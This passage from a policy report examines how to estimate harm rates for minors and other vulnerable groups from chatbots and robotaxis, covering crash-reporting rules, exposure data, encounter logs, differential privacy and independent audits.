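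Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Some teenagers who lose access to a chatbot will turn to a counsellor instead, but others won't talk to anyone. If robotaxis stop serving streets near schools, some families will drive instead, perhaps less safely. Age checks may require every adult to hand over an identity document.

Decision-makers can weigh the two errors by assigning a rough loss to each. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile if the rate ratio is above 2, that introducing it when the ratio is lower loses 1 unit, and that failing to introduce it when the ratio is higher loses 4. Introducing the safeguard then has the lower expected loss if the probability of a ratio above 2 is more than 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

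With the same kind of distributions as before and the better survey, that probability is 77%. Multiplying *b* by 1.5 reduces it to 41%. Both figures are well above the 20% threshold, so the safeguard is justified either way, even though the probability changes a lot. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 80% and neither figure would justify the safeguard. People who disagree about what to do may therefore be disagreeing about the costs, which a reporting study won't resolve.

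Those costs depend on how many people are harmed, which the rate ratio doesn't measure, but the ratio matters for deciding where to apply safeguards. If a safeguard costs the same in every conversation and prevents the same fraction of harms, a ratio of 3 means it prevents three times as many harms per conversation with minors as per conversation with adults.

For the chatbot, the evidence seems good enough to justify measures that are easy to adopt and reverse, such as stricter handling of conversations about self-harm when the user may be a minor, but the rate ratio alone is too weak a basis for banning minors. A temporary measure should come with a review date and a funded study of reporting, or it will become permanent by default.

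### A reporting template

Six entries are enough for a reader to check the result or redo it with other assumptions. The right-hand column shows these entries for the invented chatbot after the better survey.

| Entry | Chatbot example |
|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | One conversation |
| Group definition | Users whose true age is under 18 on the day of the conversation, in both the harm records and the exposure figures |
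| Sources | Harms: incident database, 100 records, 12 involving minors. Share of conversations: usage survey. Relative reporting: judgement, no study available |
| Assumed limits | Minors have 5% to 6% of conversations; *b* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Interval | Rate ratio of 1.4 to 5.2 from the assumed limits alone; 0.8 to 9.5 with sampling error |
| Tipping point | With a 6% share, the ratio falls to 1 if *b* is 2.1, and the interval for chance first includes 1 if *b* is 1.2 |

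## What operators should record and publish

The sources in that template are a survey and a guess, but the chatbot's operator could have counted minors' conversations, at least roughly, from its own records. Someone already has, or could collect, most of the other missing numbers too.

| Missing number | Who could supply it | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Miles by place, month and hour | Robotaxi company | Total exposure |
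| Encounters with children and with adults | Robotaxi company, from its sensors | Children's share of exposure (*p*) |
| Conversations by age band | Chatbot company | Minors' share of exposure (*p*) |
| Age and disability of each person hurt | Police and hospitals | Group's share of recorded harms (*c*) |
| Overlap between company reports and hospital records | Nobody alone | Relative reporting (*b*) |

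Adding the age band of each person hit to public crash records would probably do the most good for the least effort. Analysts could then compare the ratio of children to adults among pedestrians hit by two kinds of car, without needing exposure figures.

Operators cannot fill in the last row on their own because they do not know about harms that nobody reported to them. Publishing usage figures would therefore help a lot, but it would not be enough to determine the rate ratio.

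### What US crash reports contain

Since 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has given companies in the US five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. The order applies if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. For automated vehicles, but not for driver assistance, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and must report lesser property damage monthly. They can leave out damage of $1,000 or less unless the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

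That last rule removes many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. Being hit while stationary is a good control event, so analysts have lost some of the data they could use in place of mileage. The loss is modest, because human drivers seldom report such minor crashes to the police and the comparison would have excluded most of them anyway.

Teoh and colleagues read every crash narrative, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. They also propose one record per crash, or at least a marker on the most complete record when a crash has several. Companies would code injuries on KABCO, the scale in police crash data that runs from K for killed to O for no apparent injury. Companies could no longer redact an entire narrative, and they would use standard codes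 for the damage and the type of crash.

The 2025 order does some of this. Only one company now has to report each crash, unless another company has materially different information. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields, but one of them is the crash narrative.

NHTSA has refused to require companies to report mileage. Its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency says that requiring mileage would increase the burden on companies and that it can request the figures during an investigation.

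The argument that reporting mileage is too burdensome is weak for robotaxis. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and allows two hours per report. If a monthly mileage report also took two hours, the companies would spend about 1,600 hours a year on it, or 8% of the 19,208 hours that NHTSA estimates for the whole programme. The previous version took 31,319 hours. Mileage for driver assistance would take more work to report, because carmakers would have to collect it from their customers' cars.

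NHTSA's point about purpose is stronger, because an agency looking for defects can start from a single crash, as it did in Santa Monica. But researchers and city governments can't use an investigation to demand mileage data. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give supporters of mileage reporting another chance to ask for it.

Two bills in Congress would require companies to report mileage. The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), which Senator Edward Markey introduced in January, would require monthly miles by county, road type, model and major software version, along with whether anyone was in the vehicle. It covers driver assistance as well as automated vehicles. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would require only each manufacturer's quarterly total, including miles driven in paid service, and the requirement would end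 after five years. It would also replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles and stop states from requiring their own reports of the same crashes.

A fair comparison with human drivers requires figures by city, not just a national total. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers had 2.40 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have a rate 25% higher than human drivers if it drove only in San Francisco, but 35% lower if it drove only in Phoenix.

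The Senate bill would solve that problem and let analysts calculate passengers' injury rate per occupied mile. They still couldn't calculate a rate for child pedestrians or wheelchair users, because a car's miles can't be divided among the people it passes.

### Rules in the EU and US states

The EU AI Act also requires providers to report incidents but not how often people use the system. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance after release, but not to file the number of uses. The provider may well have that number, because high-risk systems must log events automatically and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

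Santoro gives August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, but an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

These duties will largely not cover this report's two main cases, because the Act leaves vehicles mostly to separate EU vehicle law and its high-risk list does not include ordinary chatbots. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but those reports also don't have to include usage figures.

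California's Senate Bill 243, as signed in October 2025, comes closest to requiring operators to report exposure. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times the chatbot referred a user to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, but it does not require such a report.

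| Rule | Harms filed | Exposure filed | Could an outsider calculate a small group's harm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Crashes | None | No |
| Senate bill (proposed) | Crashes and injuries | Monthly miles by county | For passengers, but not for groups of pedestrians |
| House bill (proposed) | Crashes | Quarterly total miles | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | None | No |
| California | None | Crisis referrals | No |
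| New York | None | None | No |

California's figure is a rough count of conversations in which the chatbot detected a crisis. It isn't broken down by age and doesn't count bad replies. An operator whose software misses half of the crises may appear to have fewer vulnerable users than it does.

### Counting the people a car passes

A robotaxi has to track nearby pedestrians to drive, so it could also count them. The software would add each encounter to a tally for that neighbourhood and hour, along with an estimate of whether the person was a child. Even if it stored a separate 100-byte entry for every encounter, 5 million encounters would take up only 500 megabytes.

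An encounter log omits anyone the car never detects. In the invented city used earlier, robotaxis hit children and adults equally often per encounter. Suppose the cars never detect 20% of the children, many of whom are behind parked cars, and 5% of the adults. Suppose also that a close pass, in which the car comes dangerously near someone without touching them, happens to one in 1,000 detected people and one in 100 undetected people.

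| | Children | Adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that happened | 1 million | 4 million | |
| Encounters in the log | 800,000 | 3.8 million | |
| Hits per million encounters, true | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Hits per million encounters, using the log | 15 | 12.6 | 1.2 |
| Close passes per 1,000 encounters, true | 2.8 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| Close passes per 1,000 encounters, using the log | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

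Collisions are recorded even when the car didn't detect the person, because someone reports them or the car's sensors register the impact. Missed detections therefore reduce only the denominator, and the log overstates the danger to children. For close passes, missed detections reduce the numerator as well. The log then shows the same rate for children and adults, although the true rate for children is nearly twice as high.

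Errors in guessing age complicate this further. If the software labels 10% of detected children as adults and 5% of detected adults as children, the log will show 910,000 encounters with children and 3.69 million with adults. The rate ratio for hits falls from 1.2 to 1.0, which is correct only because two errors cancel out.

An operator can measure its missed detections by having people review a random sample of its cars' recorded video. Reviewers can see people the software may have ignored, such as a child who steps out after the car has passed, but they will still miss a child who stays hidden from every camera on the car. A fixed street camera provides a more independent check because it sees the street from another angle. The analyst can then estimate each group's total encounters by dividing its logged encounters by the share that the car detected.

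### The privacy of small groups

Better records can endanger the people they are meant to protect. A log of where children walk at eight in the morning would be useful to a stalker. A chatbot company that labels users as suicidal creates a file that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Small counts can identify people even without names. If a table shows one wheelchair user on a particular street every weekday, the neighbours will know who it is.

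Operators can reduce the risk of storing people's group labels by keeping tallies for each group and deleting the individual labels. But nobody can check the accuracy of deleted labels, so the operator needs to keep a small, tightly controlled random sample of them for auditors.

*Differential privacy* protects the people counted in published figures by adding random noise to those figures. It guarantees that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a count in which each person appears at most once, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, and has a standard deviation of √2/ε here.

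| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Standard deviation of noise | 95% range when the true count is 20 | 95% range when the true count is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 14 | −10 to 50 | 19,970 to 20,030 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 17 to 23 | 19,997 to 20,003 |

The noise is the same size whatever the count, so it distorts the smallest groups' counts the most proportionally. At an ε of 0.1, the noise is 0.07% of a count of 20,000 and 71% of a count of 20.

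The problem is worse when the unit of exposure is a conversation. If one user can have up to 50 conversations in the period, the noise must be large enough to hide all 50, which raises its standard deviation to about 700. Twenty users with ten conversations each would have 200 conversations, so the standard deviation would be about 3.5 times the count.

Publishing less detailed figures reduces the error from added noise. For example, if a group has 20 members in each of 100 counties and the company adds noise once to the national total of 2,000, the error is about 0.7%. If analysts instead add up 100 noisy county figures, the error in the total is about 7%. This noise is also easier to handle than most errors in this field, because the company can publish its exact distribution and analysts can include it in their intervals.

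Harm counts are usually too small for adding random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would make a count of 12 injured children meaningless. Operators should therefore add noise only to exposure figures and protect people in harm records in other ways, such as giving an age band instead of a date of birth.

Differential privacy doesn't conceal facts about a whole group. If accurate figures showed that most residents of a psychiatric hostel talked to a chatbot about suicide, the publicity could harm every resident, including those who never used the chatbot. Organisations that represent such groups should have a say in which breakdowns operators publish.

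### Giving outsiders access

Some of these numbers are too sensitive to publish, but outsiders could still check them. In a *sampling audit*, independent reviewers go to the company, examine a random sample of encounters or conversations, and publish only the totals. Estimating a 5% share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 conversations. Estimating a 0.15% share to within 0.03 percentage points, which would suit a figure like OpenAI's for users with signs of suicidal planning, takes about 64,000. Reviewers can manage with fewer if they examine more of the conversations flagged by software, as long as they also check enough unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the software missed. The main drawback is that strangers read users' intimate conversations.

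A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could match the operator's records with hospital records and release only the results. This is the best of the three options for estimating relative reporting because it can reveal harms that were never reported to the operator. But it puts two sensitive sets of records in one place, so it needs a law that limits their use. NHTSA would be an awkward choice under its present rules because it cannot share confidential business information even with state governments.

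The third option is a panel of volunteers. Suppose 500 wheelchair users in the invented city from the section on surveys agree to let an app record how often they come near a robotaxi. If they average 17.5 encounters a year, with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is about 5%. That average would replace the estimates of outings, crossings and nearby robotaxis, and would cut the error in total encounters from 34% to 11%. This option is the best for privacy because people can decide whether to take part. But if the volunteers go out 30% more than other wheelchair users, the estimate will be 30% too high, and 500 people are far too few to measure injuries.

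Operators object to such schemes because of cost and trade secrets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, and others questioned NHTSA's estimates of how long crash reports take. NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting because of the extra work. A monthly table of encounters would take much less work than reporting every near miss, though someone would have to pay for the checks on missed detections.

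The objection about trade secrets is partly valid. Monthly mileage by county could show competitors where a company is expanding, though publishing it a few months late would reduce that risk. Miss rates could reveal weaknesses in the company's software, and giving them only to auditors would make this less likely. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage by city, so a robotaxi company can operate without keeping its mileage secret.

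A voluntary system also puts companies that count their close passes at a disadvantage, because they create evidence that lawyers and journalists can use against them. Competitors that don't count have nothing to disclose. Requiring every operator to count close passes would remove that advantage.
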